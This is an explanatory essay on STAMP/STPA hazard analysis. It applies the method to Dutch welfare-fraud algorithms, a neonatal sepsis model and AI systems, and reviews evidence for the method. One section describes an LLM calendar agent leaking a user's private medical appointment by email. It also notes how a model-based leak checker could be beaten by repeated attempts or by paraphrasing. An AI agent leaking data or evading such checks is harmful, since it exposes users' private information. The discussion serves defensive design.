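| Official finding | Legislation violated the right to private life (2020) | Use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory (2020) | Unlawful processing of personal data (2022) |

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, linked files from bodies such as municipalities, the tax authority and the immigration service. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, tax and fines. According to the State, the risk model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, and people above a cut-off became potential hits. Analysts then removed false positives, and the minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person who remained. Nobody had to tell these people about their reports, which could stay on file for two years. Agencies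 used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, but it found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. A steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

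Dobbe writes that SyRI developed risk profiles using statistical learning, but in its judgment the court found no indications of deep learning, data mining or the development of risk profiles, although the law allowed all three. The State maintained that SyRI compared existing files using a simple decision tree. The court could not check this because the State kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. For the same reason, the court found a risk of discrimination but did not establish that any had occurred.

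In control terms, the court lacked *y*, but it could still act because the law required the State to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Such a rule is useful in a control structure because a controller that cannot tell whether *x* is in *S* can refuse to let the process run.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The tax authority's model had a narrower task than SyRI. The benefits department used it from April 2013 to November 2019, according to letters to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Each month, before paying housing and childcare benefits, the department ran its draft decisions through the model. A caseworker handled the decisions with the highest risk scores, and the families waited for their money until that was done. Staff proposed indicators based on past experience, and the model repeatedly recalculated which indicators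 and thresholds worked best, according to a further letter in the same publications.

According to an official analysis in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the model did not determine whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. The department also did not use it for the checks it made after the end of each benefit year. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023) describes the score as a measure of the risk that an application contained inaccuracies. A high score was therefore a reason to look for a mistake, which is not the same as fraud.

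Yet officials accused families of fraud. Dobbe counts more than 26,000 families caught up in the scandal. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and he also reports forced divorces and suicides. His count doesn't show how many of the families the model had selected. It is also separate from the 270,000 people on the FSV blacklist, a figure from AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Some of the parents were on that list, but it covered more than benefits, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

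Official findings support Dobbe's claim that the model discriminated. One indicator was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and in July 2020 the data protection authority called the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to a research report from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch Senate, a later analysis found that a second indicator, "age-BSN" (BSN is the Dutch citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the model selected. According to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, no single indicator was enough to put someone in the highest risk category.

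His claim that AI played a "central role" in the harm is harder to confirm. The model influenced whose payment was delayed, and a delay could hurt a family with childcare bills to pay. But if the ministry's description of the process is right, officials had to make further decisions before accusing families and reclaiming money. The ministry was responsible for the model, so it had an interest in making the model's role look small. In October 2022 it hired the accountancy firm PwC to investigate whether staff had used the model for anything besides selecting applications.

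### Which conditions failed

Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, extend the control structure to courts and legislation. They treat opportunities for arbitrary conduct as hazards. Conduct is arbitrary, for example, when officials decide as they please, citizens cannot contest a decision, or the rules are too unpredictable to follow. They argue that legal thinking concentrates on correcting individual decisions and so misses flaws in the system that produces them.

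The main example is DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. DUO used an algorithm to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Five officials refined the algorithm's selection, and outside firms then visited the students' addresses. Lawyers noticed that many of the accused had a migration background and that courts were annulling most of the accusations. Each annulment corrected one student's case but did not change the algorithm. Lawyers and journalists made the system's discriminatory effect public only in the summer of 2023.

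The failures in the childcare scandal can be sorted by level, though this sorting is an interpretation, and some failures fit more than one condition.

| Level | Condition that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Goal | No constraint excluded nationality from the scoring |
| Officials handling cases | Model of the process | They took innocent families for fraudsters |
| Agency management | Observation | Objections and complaints piled up |
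| Data protection authority | Observation | It ruled eight months after the model's last use |
| Parliament | Observation | It learned how the model worked two years after its last use |

Most of the failures at levels above the caseworker were failures to observe problems, and the delays were long. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The department stopped using the model in November 2019 so that staff could work on the backlog of objections and complaints. It had not concluded that the model was discriminatory. Managers shut the model down for good only in July 2020, because it did not comply with data protection law.

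The authorities had far more power to act than the families did. Dobbe argues that a proper model of the process would have included the effects of a wrongful accusation on a family's finances and health, which would have led to constraints such as a fair way to contest the verdict. His point is about who defines *S*, because a control structure can work well and still ruin people if the only unsafe state is one in which the government pays out too much. Dobbe acknowledges that system safety methods themselves impose power relationships.

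### What changed afterwards

The ruling left the SyRI legislation without binding effect. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality data in 2021 and €3.7 million over the blacklist in 2022. At parliament's request, the government disclosed how the benefits model worked in November 2021. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists the documents. The Netherlands also gained an algorithm watchdog and a public register of algorithms, and TU Delft reports that Dobbe was involved in creating both.

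The disclosures, the register and the watchdog mainly improve observation. Dobbe considers transparency useful but no guarantee of safe outcomes. He and a student studied the Wajong, a disability benefit for young people, and found that its recipients are at risk when one agency changes its algorithm without checking the effect on benefits that other agencies administer. Each agency may have a working control loop while nobody controls the interaction between them. He said that rules for the responsible design of algorithms did not yet cover these effects on other agencies' benefits.

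Nouws and Dobbe want feedback that can send a system back to its designers. A caseworker who finds a serious flaw in a model's output should be able to have the model changed, not just correct the case at hand. This would let the people who first notice a problem act on it. DUO's officials could correct the algorithm's selections but did not remove its bias, so caseworkers would also need information about patterns across cases.

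### Does "inadequate control" explain anything?

A sceptic could object that STAMP fits every accident by definition. If *S* contains only states that cannot lead to a loss, then any loss proves that *x* left *S*, and so that control was inadequate. Blaming inadequate control therefore adds little to saying that something went wrong.

Dobbe's treatment of the childcare scandal is open to this objection. He finds fault under all four conditions in a single sentence. Under the ability to act, he notes that the system informed decisions, but this suggests the condition was met, since the authorities could affect families too easily. Under observation, he lists the illegitimate inputs, but using nationality could equally count as breaking a constraint, which would put it under the goal, and sorting facts under headings explains little when the same fact fits under several.

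An account of this kind is informative when it includes a claim that could be false. If one condition was decisive, repairing it alone would have prevented much of the harm. Suppose someone blames the scandal on the risk model's use of nationality. Removing that indicator would have changed whose applications went to a caseworker, but it would not have stopped officials from mistaking errors for fraud. Researchers could test the claim by comparing families the model selected with similar families it did not. If officials accused both groups equally often, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the control structure.

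Analysts can also write down their assumptions before an accident happens. Before the Moerdijk restart, they could have recorded the assumption that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst, and required a new test whenever the catalyst's composition changed. Leveson recommends watching for changes in such assumptions, but she identified this one after the explosion, when it was easy to see which assumption mattered. Her evidence from 2004 also depends on hindsight. She reported that STAMP analyses of several accidents found more causal factors than the official investigations did, but analysts who know how an accident ended can always find more factors. A fairer test would give analysts only the design, without telling them about the accident.

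## Hazard analysis step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's procedure for working out what could go wrong with a design before an accident happens. It applies the ideas of STAMP and has four steps.

| Step | What the analyst starts with | What the analyst ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | What stakeholders value, and what the designers can control | Losses, a system boundary, hazards and safety constraints |
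| 2. Draw the control structure | The constraints, and knowledge of who and what runs the system | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
| 3. Find unsafe control actions | The commands in the diagram and the list of hazards | Unsafe control actions, each linked to a hazard |
| 4. Write loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the diagram | Possible causes, and requirements that deal with them |

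Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before engineers have settled the design, and they expect analysts to revise earlier steps as they learn more. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for software that learns by trial and error, counts writing requirements as a separate fifth step.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, and its 2026 revision includes entries for each step. One of the systems, an early-warning model for sepsis in premature infants, is simple enough to follow all the way through.

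After their first week of life, newborns can develop late-onset sepsis from bacteria in their surroundings. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests help little until the disease is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics as soon as they suspect sepsis, although early antibiotics have side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a linear regression model that estimates an infant's risk before doctors suspect sepsis. The model runs in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors do not use, so the analysis of its clinical use is about simulated use.

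### Step one: losses, boundary and hazards

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to identify the stakeholders, find out what each one values and turn each value into a loss. A loss should not mention a cause such as "human error", because the analyst does not yet know what will cause the losses.

For the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues name the infants, their parents, physicians and other clinicians, hospital management and the development team as stakeholders. They list five losses:

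- L1: loss of life or injury
- L2: loss of time
- L3: loss of reputation or credibility
- L4: loss of patient privacy
- L5: loss of quality, in care or in the technology

They then draw three system boundaries, around data collection, model development and clinical use. Different people make the decisions inside each boundary, so the hazards differ. In data collection, one hazard is that the training data contains features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such data could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness, in which case it would do well in tests but give no early warning on the ward.

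There are three hazards in clinical use:

- H1: The physician does not understand, or misunderstands, the model's output. [L1, L2, L3, L5]
- H2: The physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics. [L1, L3, L5]
- H3: The physician diagnoses sepsis too late. [L1, L3, L5]

The codes in brackets link each hazard to its losses. Leveson and Thomas want a hazard to describe the state of the whole system without referring to any one component. H1 does not meet that standard because a physician's misunderstanding is a possible cause of a hazard, like the distracted operator they give as an example of this mistake. A hazard in their form might be "an infant with sepsis goes without treatment". That wording would also include cases where the physician diagnoses correctly but the drugs arrive late, which none of the three hazards covers.

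Analysts get safety constraints by inverting the hazards. Rismani and colleagues do not write any for the sepsis model, but inverting H3 would give "physicians must diagnose sepsis early enough to treat it". A constraint can also specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, for example that staff must notice a late diagnosis and start treatment at once. Constraints should not specify a particular solution yet, since that could rule out better ones. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses the same inversion for hazards from advanced AI.

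### Who decides which losses count

An STPA starts with a list of losses, and every later entry traces back to one of them. If the list omits a loss, the analysis will contain no hazards or requirements for it, but it may still look thorough.

Any stakeholder's loss can count, but Leveson and Thomas also allow management, regulators or customers to define the list of losses, and these groups may leave out what matters to others. For the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues relied on a published paper and conversations with people who had built the model. Parents are among the stakeholders, but the list includes no loss specific to them, such as having no say in their child's treatment.

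A more serious omission is that the team's analysis of text-to-image tools does not treat people shown in sexual images made without consent as stakeholders, or count their injury as a loss. The losses it lists are of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, which the team drew from the values of artists, engineers and staff responsible for ethical questions. One hazard is that the system generates an unsafe image, and the team counts these sexual images among the problems the analysis uncovered. Yet the analysis links the hazard only to diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation.

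Listing more losses would not settle how to weigh one against another. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what counts as safe. They call for deliberation about the politics of a system's development and the context in which it is used, with channels for stakeholders to raise problems. They see deliberation as the goal of AI safety, not just a means to it.

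An earlier version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), takes its idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if neither is better than the other but they differ so much in kind that the choice still matters. On Chang's view, even enough knowledge would not always produce a ranking, and someone facing such a choice has to commit to one option, which creates a reason for it.

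Not every trade-off is hard in this sense. If the hospital lowers the threshold for a sepsis alarm, sick infants get treatment earlier, but more healthy ones get antibiotics they don't need. Doctors could in principle compare both effects in deaths and disabilities, so better evidence might settle the question. A stricter filter on an image generator protects the people depicted but limits artists, and it is much less clear what evidence could settle which matters more.

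Deliberation alone does not give weaker parties influence. Dobbe warned in 2022 that system safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because they require someone to model a situation formally. He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants analysts to be open about it and vulnerable people to have a say. He also co-authored the sepsis and text-to-image analyses, so being aware of the problem was evidently not enough to prevent it.

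Rismani and colleagues claim only that a written list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. Their own lists support this claim, since anyone can read them and see who is missing. But a company that keeps its analysis private would not face that challenge.

### Step two: the control structure

The next step is to draw the control structure, placing those with more authority higher up. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. The diagram shows what information people and machines can send each other, not how they are physically connected. An arrow from a manager to a nurse means that the manager can give the nurse commands, though the nurse may not obey them.

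Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In their aircraft example, a brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs a signal, such as wheel speed, that shows when the aircraft is skidding. We can try the same reasoning on the sepsis model, though Rismani and colleagues do not. A physician who must order a blood test when sepsis is likely has to know the infant's condition and how far to trust the alarm. The physician therefore needs to see both the alarm and how often it has been wrong on that ward.

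Rismani and colleagues draw two diagrams for clinical use because the hospital could introduce the model in two ways.

| | Physicians may use the alarm | Physicians must use the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest controller | Physician | Early-warning system |
| Role of the alarm | Feedback to the physician | Command to the physician |
| Number of commands | 2 | 3 |

The software is the same in both diagrams, and only the hospital's policy differs. Rismani and colleagues consider it essential to record such shifts in control. Leveson and Thomas are less concerned about mistakes over who controls whom. An analyst who treats a command as feedback will not examine in step three what happens when it comes late, but will in step four, which covers late feedback. An analyst would probably find the late alarm with either diagram. The second diagram is still useful because it shows that the physician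 has lost some freedom to disregard a false alarm.

Both diagrams leave out nurses and parents for simplicity, though Rismani and colleagues expect them to be involved. If a nurse is the first to see the alarm, the diagrams omit the person who decides whether to call the physician.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analyst now considers four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use. The table sorts the ones they describe into these four types. The entries in italics are additions to illustrate the last column.

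| Command | Not given | Given when it leads to a hazard | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician orders a blood culture | No order when the infant needs a test | Unnecessary order | Order comes too early or too late | *Not applicable, because an order has no duration* |
| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment when the infant has sepsis | Treatment based on a misinterpretation | Treatment comes too early or too late | *Antibiotics stop before the infection has cleared* |
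| System raises an alarm | No alarm when the risk is high | False alarm, or too many alarms | Alarm comes late | *Alarm stops before anyone has responded* |

A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the form, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The physician does not order a blood culture while the infant is developing sepsis [H3]." The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every situation. The context must also describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "Treatment based on a misinterpretation" breaks this rule because a misinterpretation is a cause, and causes belong in step four.

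Commands that specify an amount need extra care. Leveson and Thomas point out that an aircraft's brake computer can brake at the right moment but too weakly, or harder on one side than on the other. Similarly, a physician can prescribe the right antibiotic in the wrong dose.

STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard might catch it. A senior doctor might notice that nobody has ordered the test, but the hospital would still want the first doctor to order it. This rule stops an analyst from dismissing a danger by assuming that a colleague or a backup will catch it. It also makes the list long, and the list doesn't include estimates of how likely each entry is.

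According to Leveson and Thomas, the four forms are provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command must fall into one of the four columns. This does not guarantee that the analyst has thought of every command or every context. For example, the diagrams do not include a nurse, so the table has no row for a nurse silencing an alarm.

### Step four: loss scenarios and requirements

The last step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The analyst checks the control loop for missing feedback, an inaccurate model of the process, a flawed decision rule or a broken part. The analyst also looks for cases in which the command was right but was not carried out properly. For example, the physician may order a test in time but the laboratory loses the sample.

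In one scenario from the sepsis analysis, the model raises no alarm, the physician takes this to mean that the risk is low, and treatment comes too late. Without the model, the physician might have kept looking for signs of illness. An accuracy test would count this as one missed case but would not show that the miss had made the physician less watchful.

Analysts then derive requirements from the scenarios. Rismani and colleagues leave this step out of their guideline, so the requirements in the right-hand column are illustrative examples.

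| Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The physician takes the absence of an alarm to mean low risk | Physicians must order a test when they see clinical signs, with or without an alarm |
| Frequent false alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable alerts | The hospital must record how many alarms clinicians dismiss, and review the threshold when the share passes an agreed limit |
| The physician does not understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test | The alarm must show which measurements raised the risk estimate |

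The last requirement is fairly easy to meet here. A linear regression model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the software can list the largest contributions. The requirement would be much harder to meet with a large neural network.

False alarms should have a requirement of their own because even a low rate can produce many of them. Suppose a ward has 20 infants, and the model assesses each of them every hour and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of assessments. Staff will hear 20 × 24 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms a day. If one infant a week develops sepsis, there are about 34 false alarms for every real case. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but the model would then miss more infants who are ill, so the hospital still has to choose between two losses when it sets the threshold.

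### What AI changes

The other two cases differ from the sepsis model in both the technology and the role of people.

| Case | Type of AI | Role of people | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Linear regression | A physician makes the final decision | Talks with developers and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | Nobody approves each dose | Regular meetings with two researchers over several months |
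| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generation | An artist uses the system as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

Shalaleh Rismani carried out the analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had her co-authors review the results. She drew nine control diagrams, using three boundaries for each case. She and her colleagues then used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

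They found that the four steps work for AI but need adapting:

- In step one, PHASE adds social harms, such as lost privacy or unfair treatment, to the usual safety and performance losses. Analysts check their list against regulations and published classifications of algorithmic harm. They draw boundaries around the processes of building and using a model, because developers can choose the data but have little control over what the model learns from it.
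- In step two, the same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, like the sepsis alarm. Datasets and safety filters also appear in the diagram.
- Step three needs the least change, but whether a command is unsafe often depends on the social setting and not on technical timing.
- In step four, PHASE adds scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards, for instance after retraining.

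In the insulin case, the hazards an analyst finds depend on where the system boundary is drawn. A learning agent sets the dose and its timing, a pump delivers the insulin, and a glucose monitor reports back. With the boundary drawn around these three parts, Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions, all of them technical, such as too large a dose or a faulty glucose reading. With the boundary drawn around the model's design, they found that developers might train the agent on too narrow a group of patients, so that it doses other people badly. An analyst who studied only the working device could have missed this fairness problem.

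In the text-to-image case, many problems came from coordination between teams. One team sets the requirements for filtering the training data and another builds the product. If the first team has too many reviews, its requirements may arrive late, and the product team may go ahead with outdated filters. Testing the finished model would not show that an overloaded review team was the cause. Overly strict filtering of non-English material can also make the dataset less diverse.

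Some of the changes have precedents in Leveson and Thomas, who already let analysts include losses such as loss of reputation or sensitive information, and treated people and organisations as controllers. The scenarios about changing abilities add more, because a learning agent may change its behaviour during use, while a traditional brake computer behaves the same way until someone reprograms it.

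Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE supports analysis of the whole system, draws attention to social factors and harms, links each harm to whoever can prevent it, and helps people track new hazards over time. The sepsis case supports the third claim. If a physician misdiagnoses an infant, an analyst can trace the misdiagnosis to a gap in the data, a flaw in the model, the physician's misunderstanding of the alarm, or a combination of these.

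The evidence for monitoring over time is weaker because the study does not report repeating an analysis after a system changed. The evidence for all four benefits comes from the team's reflection on its work and from trials with students and workshop participants. The study shows what PHASE makes possible, but without a comparison group it cannot show how much PHASE improves on other methods.

Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that commands and feedback poorly describe how people make decisions together. They add that analysts can include social factors but can also leave them out. As a remedy, they propose that several different analysts work separately and compare their lists.

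### Rules for an agent's tools

An STPA usually ends in written requirements that people have to follow. For an AI agent (a language model that acts by using software tools), some requirements can become rules that another program enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email.

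In the example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The leak comes from combining a tool that reads private data with one that sends messages, and it happens without an attacker or a tool malfunction.

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA that runs from what people value to a rule a computer can check.

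| | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | Other people attending the event |
| Loss | Private information leaks | People learn of changes too late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells all attendees about a change |
| Enforceable rule | No email contains data that its recipient is not allowed to see | One email to each attendee directly follows every change |

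A program cannot easily judge what is "essential", but it can compare a label on data with the name of a recipient. Doshi and colleagues therefore want tools to label their data as private or public and to state what they can do (such as read or write) and whether their output is trustworthy. They propose adding these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Anything the agent derives from private data would be treated as at least as private as the original, so the agent could not evade the rule by paraphrasing.

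A separate program would intercept every use of a tool and treat it in one of four ways:

- It blocks forbidden actions, such as emailing private data.
- It requires certain actions, such as notifying attendees after a change.
- It allows safe actions without asking the user.
- It asks the user to confirm doubtful ones.

The alternative is to have a second model check for leaks, which makes them less likely but cannot rule them out. If the second model stopped 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting through at least once.

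Strict rules can interfere with each other. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that would block all emails once the agent has read the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so this policy would stop it from notifying anyone about the change. They suggest a more flexible policy that hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

To test the idea, they described the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants.

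This result is proved only for a model of the system and for sequences up to that length. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool use. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, which a company can check more easily for its own tools than for outside ones, and it covers only the hazards that someone wrote down. Doshi and colleagues note that the agent might delete an important event, but neither of their rules would prevent that. They limit the approach to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

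### Language models as analysts

Working through every command in four forms is slow and repetitive, so researchers have begun to give the job to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that such a tool can itself endanger safety, because it may cite a standard that does not exist or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

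Their own tool divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program:

1. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
2. The program creates an empty slot for each of the four forms of every command.
3. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or explains why that form does not apply.
4. The model writes a safety constraint for every unsafe control action.
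5. The program checks the result for problems such as vague language, overconfidence and unverified standards.

If the program finds errors, it will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason. The engineer can always read the faulty analysis to repair it.

The slots prevent the model from skipping a form, but they cannot make up for a command missing from the control structure. This seems to matter a lot in practice. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the tool analysed its own design, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. At four slots per command, that is 12 and 62 commands. The models therefore seem to have differed mainly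 in how they drew the system in step two, before the program created any slots.

Nobody knows which of these analyses was better. The longer lists may contain real hazards that the shorter ones missed, or they may split the same hazard into many entries. Practising safety engineers have not independently scored the analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing. All five models were older ones, so newer models may do better.

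The tool can compare the work of several models, but deciding whether two entries mean the same thing is difficult. An early version matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when models gave the same controller different names. The current version matches entries by shared words, and its match rate is 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings. Even real agreement would be weak evidence if the models share blind spots.

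Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether written instructions make a model more careful. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations or leaving out one of the four forms, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without instructions and 1.85 with 21 rules specific to safety analysis. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The improvement from the specific rules is large, but the team wrote both the rules and the scoring guide. The scores also measure how carefully a model writes, and a carefully written analysis can still miss a hazard.

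Tetteh and colleagues report that another result did not hold up. They had applied STPA to their own tool and derived eight further rules, about matters such as keeping logs and recording which model did the work. An early experiment suggested that the tool's analysis of itself covered more of these eight topics when the tool had stronger instructions. When the team repeated the experiment with fixed settings, the model covered six topics with no instructions and three with the full set. Their measure searches for keywords, so it tends to give longer texts higher scores.

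They want a qualified engineer to review everything the tool produces. That engineer is in a similar position to the official who checks a fraud model's decisions, because reading 183 entries shows whether each one is plausible but not what is missing. Engineers could reduce this problem by listing the losses and drawing the control structure themselves before looking at the model's version, since an omission in either affects every later step.

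## Whether the method finds hazards that others miss

A long list of unsafe control actions is worth the effort only if it includes hazards that engineers would otherwise have missed, and in principle it should. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sort scenarios by whether something fails and whether the result is dangerous. According to the slides, fault trees and STPA both cover dangerous failures, but only STPA covers dangerous scenarios in which nothing has failed. Their example is a spacecraft whose landing legs sent false signals as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

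An engineer drawing a fault tree could still have written "software cuts the engines too early" and asked what might cause it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who use STPA find more hazards.

### Students and regulators

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and knew of no earlier experiment that had done so. They randomly divided 21 University of Stuttgart students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training. At the end of each session, the group agreed on one list of safety requirements, which gave nine lists in total,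 three for each method.

The figures below are averages. The last column divides the first by the time taken.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types | Minutes taken | Share of requirements per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 | 16% |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 | 21% |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 | 23% |

The groups using STPA wrote the longest lists and took the longest, and both differences were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the older methods more efficient, but they measure efficiency by time alone. The STPA groups listed slightly more items per hour. However, they used 116 minutes of the two hours students had for each task, so a complete STPA might have taken them much longer.

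The experiment doesn't show whether STPA led the students to different hazards. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so either the lists had nothing in common or the totals include the same requirement more than once. If all three groups wrote that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving, that requirement may have counted three times. The measure also counts trivial and vital requirements equally. The classification of types may have favoured STPA, since it came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, and a student in the same research group was developing software for STPA. With only three lists per method, one unusually good session could have changed the result.

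Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 comparison of STPA with the standard safety process for civil aircraft, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example. The standard process combines several methods, including fault trees and FMEA. Leveson, Thomas and their co-authors reported that STPA identified hazards that this process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human behaviour and operations. They were assessing their own method, so this was not an independent test.

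The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later sponsored a study that was closer to a blind test than Leveson's accident analyses were. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The experts saw what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had done the analysis.

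One of the systems shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust, for example when a pilot abandons a take-off. On the ground this keeps the aircraft on the runway, but the same command in flight could bring the aircraft down. The analysts therefore asked what could make the software treat a flying aircraft as one on the ground with a stuck engine. According to vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, the project identified three design flaws that could shut down both engines:

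- Two failures could combine in an unexpected way, during take-off, flight or landing.
- A single failure could affect several software systems at once and cause a shutdown in flight.
- Three systems could interact, without any failure, if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

Another team had meanwhile collected records of actual events. In 2016 the thrust system shut down both engines on an aircraft, which caused only delays. In 2018 it happened again. That aircraft landed safely but got stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Mechanics found no broken part. Investigators traced the problem to flaws in the design, which violated a regulation that the approval process should have enforced. vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

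This is the best evidence in the method's favour. The analysts didn't know about the events, and the flaws they found were in approved aircraft that were already flying. But no second team spent the same number of hours re-examining the systems with fault trees, so some of the benefit may have come from having new people look at an old design. The matches also don't show how many of the other findings were false alarms, or how many events in service the analysts failed to anticipate. John Thomas, who co-wrote the evaluation, is not a neutral evaluator, since he describes himself in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) as a co-developer of STPA and an industry adviser.

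In a survey, all the experts thought that STPA could reveal interactions that current methods may overlook. When asked whether it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69 percent said yes, 6 percent said no and 25 percent gave no answer. These percentages fit a group of 16, in which 6 percent would be one person. The causes of the two 737 MAX crashes were well known by then, so hindsight may have influenced the answers.

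### Google's outages

Google has used STPA since 2020 to prevent outages. Its systems are mostly software, so its experience is closer to AI than the wheel brake example is. In the pilot study, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the pilot's conclusion that an analysis done at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Tim Falzone, a Google engineer, and the same John Thomas wrote the account of the pilot.

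If both engineers worked half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's work, which is little time for preventing four major incidents at a company of that size. But nobody saw the incidents being prevented. Someone had to judge that engineers would have found the defects in time, recognised how serious they were and repaired them properly, and that judgement is easier to make about incidents that have already happened.

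In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) use an outage to explain the kind of problem they look for. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping Google's services running.) Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. In 2021 this program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low. It calculated a new quota that was also far too low, then held the change for several weeks so that someone could object. Nobody did, because the system didn't tell anyone about it. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

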